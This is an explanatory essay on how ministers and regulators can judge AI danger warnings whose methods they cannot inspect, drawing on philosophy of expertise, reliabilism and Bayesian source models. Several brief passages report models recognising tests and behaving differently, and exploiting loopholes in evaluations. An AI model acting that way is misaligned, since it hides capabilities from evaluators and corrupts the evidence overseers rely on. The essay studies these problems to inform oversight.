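# Acting on AI danger warnings from methods that decision-makers cannot check

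## What is the problem with a warning that cannot be checked?

A capability warning is a report that an AI system has, or will soon have, a dangerous capability, such as attacking computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Most come from the companies that build the systems, and others come from government institutes and a few nonprofit testing organisations. The people who have to act on these warnings (ministers, regulators, company boards) can rarely examine how the senders reached their conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives two of the reasons: the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood, and developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

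Suppose a laboratory tells a minister that an unreleased model can break into critical computer systems, such as those that run hospitals and the electricity grid. The minister cannot examine the model or the tests. The laboratory provides a conclusion of a sentence or two and some scores, perhaps the share of practice attacks that succeeded, but not the tasks that produced them. The minister can otherwise consider only what they know about the laboratory, including whether its earlier claims held up and what it stands to gain.

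Real warnings are similarly hard to check. Companies usually publish test results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that details of how a company reached those results can be scant. Outsiders who get access to a model see little more. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release but got four. Under a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

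The sender's interests are harder to judge than they seem. A warning can advertise the strength of a product or lead to rules that rivals will find harder to meet, but it also invites scrutiny from regulators. The motives for keeping the tests secret can be just as unclear. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) study algorithms that decide such things as who gets a loan or a job interview. They treat the firms and agencies behind those algorithms as agents of the public whose interests may differ from the public's, and conclude that an agent's reasons for secrecy "should not be accepted at face value". A laboratory that withholds its hacking tests may be keeping attack code out of the wrong hands or hiding a weak test, and outsiders cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

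### Why a method resists inspection

Here, a method is uninspectable when the person relying on it cannot examine how it works. In a 2016 analysis of algorithms, Burrell distinguished three causes: someone keeps the method secret, the reader lacks the skill to follow it, or the method is of a kind that people cannot follow. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one does little for the others.

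When a method cannot be checked because it is secret, disclosure can help. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess it, but its maker claimed trade secrecy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, unable to verify the method, allowed judges to use it only with written warnings and never as the deciding factor. A law that forced disclosure would remove most of that difficulty. The disclosure would not have to be public. Cofone and Strandburg argue for regimes that release different information to different audiences, in stages or through an intermediary. A laboratory might then show a few cleared officials information that would be reckless to publish.

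The minister may also lack the skill to check the warning. Even if the laboratory handed over every file, the minister would be looking at code and test logs and would know no more than before. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016), a review of data-driven decisions in public life, recommends more technical education and independent experts who can advise the people an algorithm affects. For a minister with a week to decide, only the experts are of any use, and they are scarce. NPR reports an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. The minister may therefore find it hard to judge the adviser too, though this is an old problem and governments have some practice with it.

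Some methods are impossible for anyone to follow, even a skilled person with all the documents. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard account in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether its output deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if, given what sort of being the person is, knowing them all is impossible. The weaker definition covers all of the minister's troubles, including a locked filing cabinet. The stronger one covers only the cases that full access would not solve. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too many for any person or group to retrace.

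Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that "relevant elements" is too loose. A scientist can know the outcome of each step if a simulation is divided into a few large ones, but if it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. He also examines a stricter definition from Durán and Formanek, under which a process is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. The classic example is the proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours suffice for any flat map), which relies on a computer having checked more than 1,000 configurations. Beisbart finds this definition too narrow as well, since someone might confirm that every step is correct and still not understand why the result came out as it did. A large AI model is opaque under any of these definitions, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical "weights" that training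 has adjusted automatically, and no engineer wrote down what each is for. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some of the opacity in machine learning does not come from the observer's limitations, so better observers might not remove it.

When decision-makers cannot check a method, their remaining option is to look at how often its outputs have been right. Philosophers dispute whether a good record is enough to justify trust, but a minister can at least ask for one.

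The hypothetical involves all three obstacles, and a laboratory can easily pass one off as another. Nobody fully understands these models, but that is no reason to withhold the list of test tasks, the number of attempts the model had at each, or the rule for counting a success, all of which are surveyable. Cofone and Strandburg argue more generally that people often overstate technical opacity, since there is plenty to disclose about even the most inscrutable algorithm.

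### Auditing the method and checking the result

Auditing how a result was produced is different from checking whether it is true. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, similarly distinguishes the accuracy of a procedure from the accuracy of its output. In his main example, two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network in 2016 to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and reported an accuracy of about 95 per cent. The figure held up when they varied the network and looked for flaws in the data. Durán objects that none of this gives anyone grounds to believe that a person is a criminal because of the shape of his mouth.

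Beisbart makes the corresponding distinction for climate models. A simulation may correctly yield a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres *in the model*, but whether the real sea will rise that much is a further question. For the minister, an audit might establish that the laboratory's model completed 40 of 50 practice intrusions, under fair rules and with no human help, but it would leave open whether the model could get into a working hospital network.

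The government could investigate that question directly by having its own specialists test the model on a replica of a hospital network. If the model gets in, the claim has corroboration, meaning support from a source other than the one that made it, even if the laboratory's own tests were sloppy. A clean audit of those tests would remove a reason for doubt but add no independent evidence. Nor would a bad audit refute the claim, because a careless test can still reach the right answer. Corroboration is attractive in practice because it requires access to the model, or at least to something the model has done, but not necessarily to the sender's method.

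### Where the evidence comes from

Most warnings rest on capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do a dangerous task or a task that stands in for it. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. To test hacking, they might ask it to find a flaw in a piece of software or take control of a practice network. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts that testers use to try to get the model's best performance. An evaluation can go wrong at any of its several stages, but the most common worry is that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that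 it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. He also thinks the findings can be very meaningful, and Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce ranks them among the best evidence the industry has.

Researchers use interpretability tools to draw conclusions about a model from its internal computations as well as its answers. This generally requires white-box access, which is permission to examine the model's weights and internal activity. A neural network passes information through layers, each of which makes it more abstract. In a network that handles images, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces. Researchers look for internal patterns that correspond to something they care about, such as whether the model is treating its situation as a test. Older explanation software such as LIME, which Durán describes, works differently.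 LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction and shows, for example, that sneezing and headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. An interpretability tool might detect something that a model's answers conceal, but the minister would still have to rely on specialists for its readings.

### What exactly the message claims

A report can also give an all-clear, stating that a dangerous capability is absent or below some stated level. The evidence behind an all-clear is very different from the evidence behind a warning. A model that takes over a practice network once has shown that it can take over that network, but a hundred failed attempts could mean that it lacks the skill, that the testers prompted it badly, or that they gave it too little time. Rost describes this as a general limit on such tests, which can show that a capability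 is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

A newer problem also affects mainly the all-clear. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as a result. Rost classes this as a separate form of opacity that disclosure does not cure, because an evaluator who has the weights and training logs may still be unable to tell what the model will do in real use. His typology is one analyst's reading of six cases, offered as a set of hypotheses, but this point does not depend on the rest of it. Warnings can be unreliable too, because the same report finds that models have become more prone to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and a model that passes a hacking test through a loophole has not shown that it can hack anything else.

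A developer's statement that it cannot rule out a danger falls between a warning and an all-clear, but readers easily mistake it for a warning. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Such a statement means that the developer could not give an all-clear. The reason may be a frightening test result or a test too weak to settle anything, and the minister should ask which.

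Even a plain warning can claim more than its test supports. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose asking what the sender claims, what the sender tested, and whether the two match. They work through GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65 per cent. On their analysis, a high score supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, and little to one about graduate-level reasoning. The same checks apply to claims about hacking. In one competition, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. That is good evidence of skill at finding flaws, but breaking into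 a power grid also requires getting to the flawed machine, staying unnoticed and knowing what to do there.

Finally, the minister needs to know whether a warning describes a current model or predicts what a future one will do. "The model can do this" reports a measurement, and somebody with access could repeat the trial next week. "The next model will be able to do this" is a forecast based on trends and judgement. Nobody can test it until that model exists, and by then it may be too late to act. AI forecasts also vary widely. The international report sets out four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to accelerating progress. A laboratory may combine a measurement and a forecast in one sentence, which makes the forecast seem as well supported by the test scores as the measurement is.

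### Putting numbers on belief

Probability can express how much a report is worth without an examination of the method behind it. The *prior probability* is how likely the minister thought the danger was before the report arrived, and the *posterior probability* is how likely it is given the report. The source's hit rate and false-alarm rate connect the two. The *hit rate* is how often the source gives a warning when the capability is present, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it gives one when the capability is absent. The *likelihood ratio* is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, or how many times more probable the warning is if the claim is true than if it is false.

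If 10 out of 100 models can break into critical systems, the prior probability that any one of them is dangerous is 10 per cent. A test with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would flag 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 8 of the 26 warnings would be true, so the posterior probability that a flagged model is dangerous is about 31 per cent. The test's likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 4:9. A warning therefore makes danger about three times as probable, but is still more likely to be false than true. The test would clear the other 74 models, 2 of them dangerous, so the probability that a cleared model is dangerous is just under 3 per cent.

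A worthless source has a likelihood ratio of 1. Durán's account of the face classifier includes an example. As a check, Wu and Zhang retrained their network on photographs with randomly assigned labels. It then missed about 51 per cent of the "criminals" and wrongly flagged close to 50 per cent of the rest, so its hit rate of about 49 per cent was almost the same as its false-alarm rate. A verdict from that network should not change anyone's beliefs, however technical it sounds.

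The minister can do this arithmetic without understanding the test, but needs the two rates. Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers can disclose error rates without exposing trade secrets or helping anyone to game the system. They would also use the pattern of errors as a clue to the sender's motives, and treat lopsided errors as grounds for demanding more disclosure. A laboratory's errors would be lopsided if, for example, most were false all-clears in the weeks before a product launch. The rates are hard to get, however, because a laboratory that reports a new capability in a new model may have hardly any settled cases to count, whereas a lender eventually finds out who repaid.

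The rates also have to account for every step between the model and the minister, including the laboratory's decision to issue a warning. Even if a careful test has a likelihood ratio of 4, the warning gives the minister no evidence of danger if the laboratory would have sent it whatever the test found.

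## Can anyone be justified in trusting a method they cannot inspect?

People rely on methods they cannot inspect for most of what they know. The philosopher John Hardwig made this case in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). People lack the time or training to gather the evidence for more than a small part of what they believe, so they rely on experts for the rest, and they usually could not assess the experts' reasons even if they heard them. The same is true of scientists in large research teams, where specialists contribute work that their colleagues cannot check, so no single member has the whole justification for the result. Either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it while relying on trust for part of the evidence. Hardwig held that a layperson can gain knowledge from an expert, but he called this reliance "blind".

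On this view the minister's position is ordinary, but that doesn't help the minister decide which laboratory to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects to calling a layperson's trust "blind", because a layperson who lacks the expert's reasons may still have good reasons to think that the expert has some. He imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while another person describes the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the descriptions until they look up and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, the minister can check whether the people who wrote a warning were in a position to know, without understanding how a model attacks a network. For example, the minister may find that they never had access to the finished model.

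### What a novice can go on

Goldman asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other ratings of expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The minister may be worse off than this novice, because often only one side has seen the model.

A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that an outsider cannot establish whether they are true. The novice can still watch how experts handle objections. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than a rival who leaves some unanswered. A quick and polished manner is a much weaker sign, since coaching can produce it. The minister could set up such an exchange between the laboratory's testers and outside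 critics, but it would be fair only if the critics had seen the tasks and the logs. Otherwise the laboratory might win because nobody else knew enough to object.

The agreement of other experts helps if they would have noticed an error, though Goldman and David Coady disagree about how much the number of experts who agree should count. Scientists at rival laboratories have usually not seen an unreleased model. If they endorse the warning, they are telling the minister that such a capability is plausible, but they are not confirming the test result.

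Credentials depend on agreement, since examiners pass the candidates who master what the examiners consider fundamental. A whole profession can therefore have plenty of credentials and little expertise, a charge the psychologist Robyn Dawes made against mental health professionals in 1994. A degree in computer security is decent evidence that someone can recognise a serious intrusion, but weaker evidence that they can predict what an AI model will do outside a test, because the field has had little time to find out who is good at predicting this.

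An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A laboratory that declares its own AI product safe has a similar interest in the result, whereas a warning that delays the product is harder to attribute to self-interest. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating its evidence to win funding, because a novice cannot detect them by comparing one member with another. Nonprofit groups that raise money to study AI dangers can be suspected of this bias too.

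Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can judge an expert's record even if they could not assess the claims when they were made, because some claims become easier to check with time. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Luck is an unlikely explanation when an expert is repeatedly right about questions with many possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can also vouch for others, including those they trained.

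A laboratory could build such a record by stating in advance which systems its model can break into and letting others watch. But Goldman concedes that a novice can only occasionally obtain the relevant record. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. The minister has more freedom than a juror but may find only a handful of settled cases, most of them about weaker models. The minister should also judge a laboratory's record at measuring current models separately from its record at forecasting future ones.

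### Reliability without inspection

The evidence so far has been about people, but computational reliabilism applies a similar idea to the method itself. Its parent theory, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. A standard illustration is an espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapt the theory to computer simulations. In their version, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. The researcher doesn't have to retrace the calculation, which Humphreys had argued no human could do.

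Reliabilism in its original form would not help the minister much, because it requires only that the process be reliable, and nobody has to show that it is. Durán and Formanek also require researchers who rely on a check of a simulation to be able to give reasons for thinking the check is reliable. Those reasons may need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. A minister could reasonably stop at something outsiders can observe, such as whether the target computer came under the model's control.

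Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification establishes that a program correctly computes the intended mathematical model, and validation compares the results with real-world measurements. For a hacking test, verification might mean checking that the scoring software counts successes correctly. Validation would mean finding out whether high-scoring models can break into real networks.

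Another source of justification is robustness, when differently built models give the same result. In 2010 Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into groups linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the group simulation predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would be infected, because it left out the detailed structure of people's contacts. The agreement on timing is a reason to think the predicted timing does not depend on a quirk of either design. The equivalent for AI would be a second team that wrote its own hacking tasks and ranked the same models in the same order as the first team did.

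The remaining sources are a method's history of successes and failures and the knowledge of the experts who build and use it. Programmers learn from failures what to avoid. For example, the software of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, was inadequately tested and gave patients overdoses, and no backup mechanism stopped it. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, but they note that it matters more than validation in climate science, where data are scarce. Judgements about a danger that has never materialised are also likely to depend more on expert knowledge, despite its weakness, because there is little to measure.

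Durán later extended the account to machine learning and sorted the indicators of reliability into three groups: the algorithm's technical performance, its connection to established science, and its treatment by the wider community through debate, testing and replication. High accuracy belongs to the first group and is not enough by itself, as shown by the face classifier that was supposed to spot criminals. A more successful example is BenevolentAI, a system that used known relations between genes, diseases and drugs to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The team largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory work supported the original proposal. Much of the reason to believe the system's output therefore came from work people did afterwards.

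Durán also warns that a method can be reliable in one setting but not in another. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Likewise, a hacking test might be reliable for practice networks but not for hospital networks. Computational reliabilism also doesn't specify how much each indicator should count, so it doesn't settle whether a minister should trust a test that has an excellent record but that leading specialists distrust.

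### Who answers for an opaque method?

Koskinen (2023) objects in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that reliabilism leaves out responsibility. Philosophers often distinguish trust from mere reliance by saying that trust can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Scientists need trust in this stronger sense because they depend on their colleagues' honesty, care and value judgements. A scientist who does not understand a microscope can still trust the people who built it, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. Koskinen argues that with an essentially opaque AI system there is nobody to trust in this way, because not even the developers understand it well enough to take full responsibility for what it does.

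Koskinen illustrates the danger with a 2018 experiment in which Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that fooled image classifiers. When they placed it in a scene, the software labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was there. A scientist would notice if a seagull were labelled a toaster, but she is concerned about equally serious errors that look plausible.

One reply is that human minds are opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people expect more transparency from automated decisions than any human decision-maker could provide. Koskinen answers that science accepts a claim because the scientist offers a public justification that others can examine, not because of what went on in the scientist's head. The output of an opaque system may have no such justification. She agrees that opacity is harmless when an AI system only suggests a hypothesis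 and researchers test it by other means.

That concession matters for the minister because a warning about hacking can be justified publicly. If the model takes over a replica of a hospital network in front of government specialists, they can examine the network afterwards, so it makes little difference that nobody can follow the model's internal computations. Koskinen's objection is much stronger against a warning that depends entirely on an opaque tool, such as one that infers a hidden ability from a model's internal activity when nobody has seen the model use it. In either case, a laboratory can name the people responsible for choosing the tasks, scoring the results and deciding to send the warning. Those people could answer for their honesty and for value judgements such as how many false alarms to accept, though not for every internal computation.

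Another objection is that decision-makers owe an explanation to the people they affect, and a method's reliability alone cannot provide one. Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, raise this objection about software that predicts reoffending. A court that jails someone has to explain why. Even if the software never made a mistake, the public would need to know whether it achieved that accuracy by morally repugnant means.

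A person can give good reasons for a decision without explaining a mechanism. Doctors do this when they cite trials to justify prescribing a drug whose workings nobody understands. A minister who delays a model's release could similarly explain who gave the warning, how often that source had been right and what harm a mistake could do. This explanation would probably satisfy the public more than it would satisfy the company. If the warning came from a government institute's secret tests, the company, like the defendant, would face a finding it had no means to contest.

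### When results cannot test the method

Computational reliabilism assumes that somebody can find out whether a method's outputs were right. Rodu and Baiocchi ask when that assumption is safe. They call judging an algorithm only by how its outputs compare with what happens "outcome reasoning". It became dominant through contests such as the Netflix Prize, in which many teams work on the same data and the organisers score their predictions on data the teams have not seen. Such a contest can show that one algorithm beats another on those data, but it doesn't guarantee how the winner will perform in the world. The alternative is "model reasoning", in which people understand how an algorithm links inputs to outputs and can argue about its future behaviour before anyone uses it.

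According to Rodu and Baiocchi, outcome reasoning is suitable in real use only if a problem meets four conditions:

- *Measurement*: someone can later compare the predictions with what happened.
- *Adaptability*: the developers can correct the algorithm soon enough for the correction to be useful.
- *Resilience*: the people with a stake in the problem can tolerate the errors that build up in the meantime.
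- *Agnosis*: those people can accept a method that may conflict with their beliefs about the subject or about what is right.

Film recommendations generally pass, because a bad suggestion does little harm and the company soon learns whether the customer liked the film. Forecasts of American presidential elections may fail on adaptability, because voters' priorities can change before anyone can apply the lessons of the last election. Resilience depends on who bears the losses. A trading firm with large reserves can lose money while it improves its algorithm, but a family with modest savings may not be able to.

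The reoffending software fails on measurement, because a court that jails everyone above a certain score never learns which of them would not have reoffended. Capability warnings have the same problem when people heed them. If the minister blocks a model and no attack follows, the block may have prevented one, or the model may never have been dangerous. Durán describes a related problem in medicine, where a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care these patients received, so a doctor who used it to send them home would have misread it.

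For a problem that fails any of the conditions, Rodu and Baiocchi prescribe model reasoning, which the minister cannot do if the method is uninspectable. They suggest a way out in a more flexible version of their scheme, which requires more direct checking when an error could do more harm. The Pew Research Center once used an algorithm to sort 44,792 Facebook posts by members of Congress according to whether they discussed sexual assault. Researchers labelled about 500 posts by hand to train it and later checked only a handful of the labels it gave the others. This was acceptable because a wrong label would hurt nobody. If errors were intolerable, people would have to check every post. By that standard, a warning of catastrophe must be checked directly, however accurate the method is on average.

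Direct checks still require some result that an outsider can recognise. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "cognitive islands" for fields in which only an expert can tell who the experts are. Such a field has no test of success that outsiders can apply and no link to another field that has one. Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful there, but he warns that novices with poor judgement choose poor advisers, whose advice makes their judgement, and so their next choice of advisers, worse. Hacking is not a cognitive island, because a hospital administrator can tell when the computers have stopped working. Predicting whether a future AI system would escape human control is much closer to one. Ministers can find advisers who agree with them whether they dismiss that risk as hype or are already alarmed by it.

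### The experimenter's regress

Experts can also lack a test of success. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress. Scientists check whether an instrument works by seeing whether it gives the right answer, but if they don't yet know the right answer, they need a working instrument to find it. Collins's main case was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. There might have been nothing to detect, or their equipment might have been worse than Weber's. A good detector would have settled the matter, but the two sides disagreed about which detectors were good.

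Collins concluded that experiment alone could not break the circle, and that scientists broke it partly by judging one another's competence. The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin disagreed. He pointed out that the critics had calibrated their detectors with artificial pulses of energy, which Weber's method was worse at finding. Weber replied that real signals might not resemble the artificial ones. Most physicists sided with the critics, and Franklin thought they had good reasons. But the calibration could persuade them only because they thought the artificial pulses were similar enough to real signals.

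Durán and Formanek observe that scientists generally believe their simulations when the results fall within an expected range. This is sensible for a familiar system but risky for a new one, because the expectation may itself be in dispute. Suppose a new model scores poorly on a hacking test. Testers who expected a weak model will accept the score, while testers who expected a strong one will suspect poor elicitation and keep trying until the score rises. Both teams have acted reasonably, and each is likely to get roughly the result it expected. The testers can calibrate by running the same test on models whose abilities they already know, but Weber's defence applies here too, since a new model may be dangerous in a way that the older ones were not.

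### Where a novel catastrophe falls short

Most of these conditions are not met for a catastrophe that has never happened. There are no past cases for validating a method or scoring an expert. Nobody can plan to learn from errors if a single missed danger could be unbearable, and heeding a warning prevents the event that would have tested it. Expert judgement then has to play a larger part, as it does in climate science, but climate scientists can at least compare their models with past temperatures. The regress is also at its worst here, because there is no known example to calibrate against.

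These failures rarely affect every part of a warning equally. A claim that a model could black out a country depends on several smaller claims, and specialists can test many of these on replicas, where failures are harmless and outsiders can see the results. The minister can be justified in believing that part of the warning without understanding the model or the laboratory's methods. The rest concerns how defenders would respond and how far the damage would spread. No existing record covers those questions, so the minister should ask the laboratory which parts of its warning rest on judgement rather than measurement.

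Replicas help less with an all-clear, because an all-clear also has to cover uses that nobody has tried. A month without an incident after release is only slight evidence that the all-clear was right, since a dangerous model could also go a month without one.

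## How far should a warning move belief, and what does a second source add?

A warning's hit rate and false-alarm rate determine how far it should move belief, but nobody can measure those rates for a danger that has never occurred. The minister can instead judge how likely the source is to be reliable, and how often it would give a warning if it were not. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann built a probability calculation on these two judgements for scientific instruments. It applies equally well to a laboratory's testers.

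### One warning

In the simplest version of this source model (as distinct from the AI model under test), a source is reliable with probability *r*, and a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source's report has no connection with the truth. It is a warning with probability *a* and an all-clear otherwise. If the AI model is dangerous, a reliable source is certain to warn and an unreliable one may do so by luck. If the AI model is harmless, only an unreliable source can warn. This gives:

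- hit rate = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*
- false-alarm rate = (1 − *r*) × *a*

Suppose the prior probability of danger is 10 per cent. The minister thinks the laboratory is 60 per cent likely to be reliable (*r* = 0.6) and that an unreliable laboratory would warn half the time (*a* = 0.5). The hit rate is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the false-alarm rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The hacking test in the earlier example had the same rates, so the likelihood ratio is again 4, and one warning raises the probability of danger to 31 per cent.

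A single warning should therefore move belief equally far whether it comes from a test that goes wrong one time in five or from a method that is either perfect or worthless. The difference matters once a second warning arrives.

Although the first warning should make the minister take the danger more seriously, it should also lower the minister's trust in the laboratory, because a source that reports something improbable is more likely to be mistaken. In 1,000 cases like this one, 100 AI models would be dangerous and 900 harmless. The laboratory would warn about 80 of the dangerous ones, 60 times because it was reliable and 20 times by luck. It would also warn about 180 of the harmless ones. Only 60 of the 260 warnings would come from a reliable laboratory, so the probability that the laboratory is reliable falls from 60 to 23 per cent.

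A source's interests affect the value of *a*. A laboratory that badly wanted to launch its product might, if unreliable, warn only 10 per cent of the time. Its warning would have a likelihood ratio of 16 and would raise the probability of danger to 64 per cent. Its all-clear would lower the probability to only 4 per cent, compared with just under 3 per cent for a laboratory with no leaning. A campaign group might, if unreliable, warn 90 per cent of the time. Its warning would raise the probability to only 23 per cent, but its all-clear would lower it to less than 1 per cent. The minister therefore learns most when a source reports against its own inclination.

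### A second warning

Suppose the laboratory runs its tests again and sends a second warning. If a faulty method always errs in the same direction, the probability of danger stays at 31 per cent, because a method that produced the first warning would produce the second whether or not the danger was real.

A second source is much more informative if its reliability is independent of the first's, so that finding one unreliable gives no reason to doubt the other. Two such sources would both warn about 64 per cent of dangerous AI models (0.8 × 0.8) but 4 per cent of harmless ones (0.2 × 0.2). If both warn, the combined likelihood ratio is 16, and the probability of danger rises to 64 per cent. If the second source gives an all-clear instead, its likelihood ratio of ¼ cancels the first source's ratio of 4, and the probability returns to 10 per cent.

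A disagreement of this kind leaves the minister's belief about the danger unchanged but alters how reliable each source seems. Both sources were 60 per cent likely to be reliable at the start. Because the danger seemed improbable to begin with, the source that warned is now about 8 per cent likely to be reliable and the one that gave the all-clear about 68 per cent. A minister who had started out alarmed would instead put more trust in the source that warned. Disagreement between testers can therefore leave officials further apart on the testers' competence than they were before.

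A source that loses credibility by giving a warning can regain it when independent sources agree. In the same example, the probability that the first laboratory is reliable falls from 60 to 23 per cent after its own warning, but rises to 48 per cent when one independent source agrees and to 66 per cent when two do. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether people reason this way. As one source after another asserted something improbable, participants' trust in them first fell and then rose, as the source model predicts. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources had a common background, such as having attended the same school. The experiments suggest that people can allow for shared origins if they are told about them.

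### Does repeating the same test help?

In Bovens and Hartmann's version, a faulty source gives a fresh random answer each time, rather than always erring in the same direction. Two warnings from one source are then some evidence that it is reliable, because a random source would often have contradicted itself. With *r* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, a single source would give two warnings for 70 per cent of dangerous AI models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7, which raises the probability of danger to 44 per cent.

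The two assumptions diverge further as the warnings accumulate. In each case below, the probability of danger starts at 10 per cent.

| Number of warnings | One source, fixed bias | One source, random errors | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| 3 | 31% | 59% | 88% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% | 99% |

If errors are random, a laboratory could make the minister almost certain by rerunning its own test. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that faulty sources in science seldom behave like this. He imagines someone trying to study unemployment in France using the prices of two kinds of fish in a Rotterdam market. The prices are useless for this, but a computer will find the same correlation between them however often it repeats the calculation. If errors were random, the second matching result would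 be a reason to trust the method. Claveau therefore assumes that an unreliable source has a fixed bias towards either positive or negative reports.

His examples of fixed bias include researchers who search their data until they find the answer they want, results falsified to please a sponsor, and drug tests on animals that lack some mechanism found in humans. A practice network is a stand-in, like a laboratory animal. If it lacks the defences of a real hospital network, an AI model will break into it in a second test as it did in the first, and the second success will not show whether the model could break into a hospital. Some faults in AI testing vary from run to run, such as a tool that sometimes crashes or a human grader who is inconsistent. Repeating the test can expose these faults, but they are probably not the ones that worry a minister most.

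Claveau does not cover every kind of fault either. A clock that always runs two minutes slow is unreliable, but anyone who knows this can correct for it. Similarly, a minister who knows that a laboratory overstates its success rates by a fifth can adjust for that and still learn something from its reports.

### Can one source be better than two?

In philosophy, the variety-of-evidence thesis is the idea that more varied evidence gives stronger support, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann found that it can fail.

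Suppose the source is 10 per cent likely to be reliable (*r* = 0.1), would warn 20 per cent of the time if it were unreliable (*a* = 0.2), and makes random errors. Two warnings from this source have a likelihood ratio of 3.8, whereas two warnings from independent sources of the same quality have a ratio of 2.4. From a prior of 10 per cent, the probability of danger rises to 30 per cent with the single source and 21 per cent with the independent pair.

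The reason is that unreliable sources of this sort rarely warn. A single source that warns twice has probably not done so by luck, so the second warning makes the first more credible. Warnings from two separate sources support each other less, because one source may be reliable while the other is not. If the AI model is dangerous, the single source will warn twice in 13.6 per cent of cases, while both independent sources will warn in only 7.8 per cent. False double warnings are about equally common, at 3.6 per cent for the single source and 3.2 per cent for the pair.

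In this random version, one source consulted twice is better than two sources only if (1 − *r*) × (1 − *a*) is more than one half, meaning the minister thought it more likely than not that the source was unreliable and would give an all-clear. This can't happen if the source is at least 50 per cent likely to be reliable. The result also depends on errors being random. Claveau proves that when the bias is fixed, two fully independent sources always provide more support than one source consulted twice.

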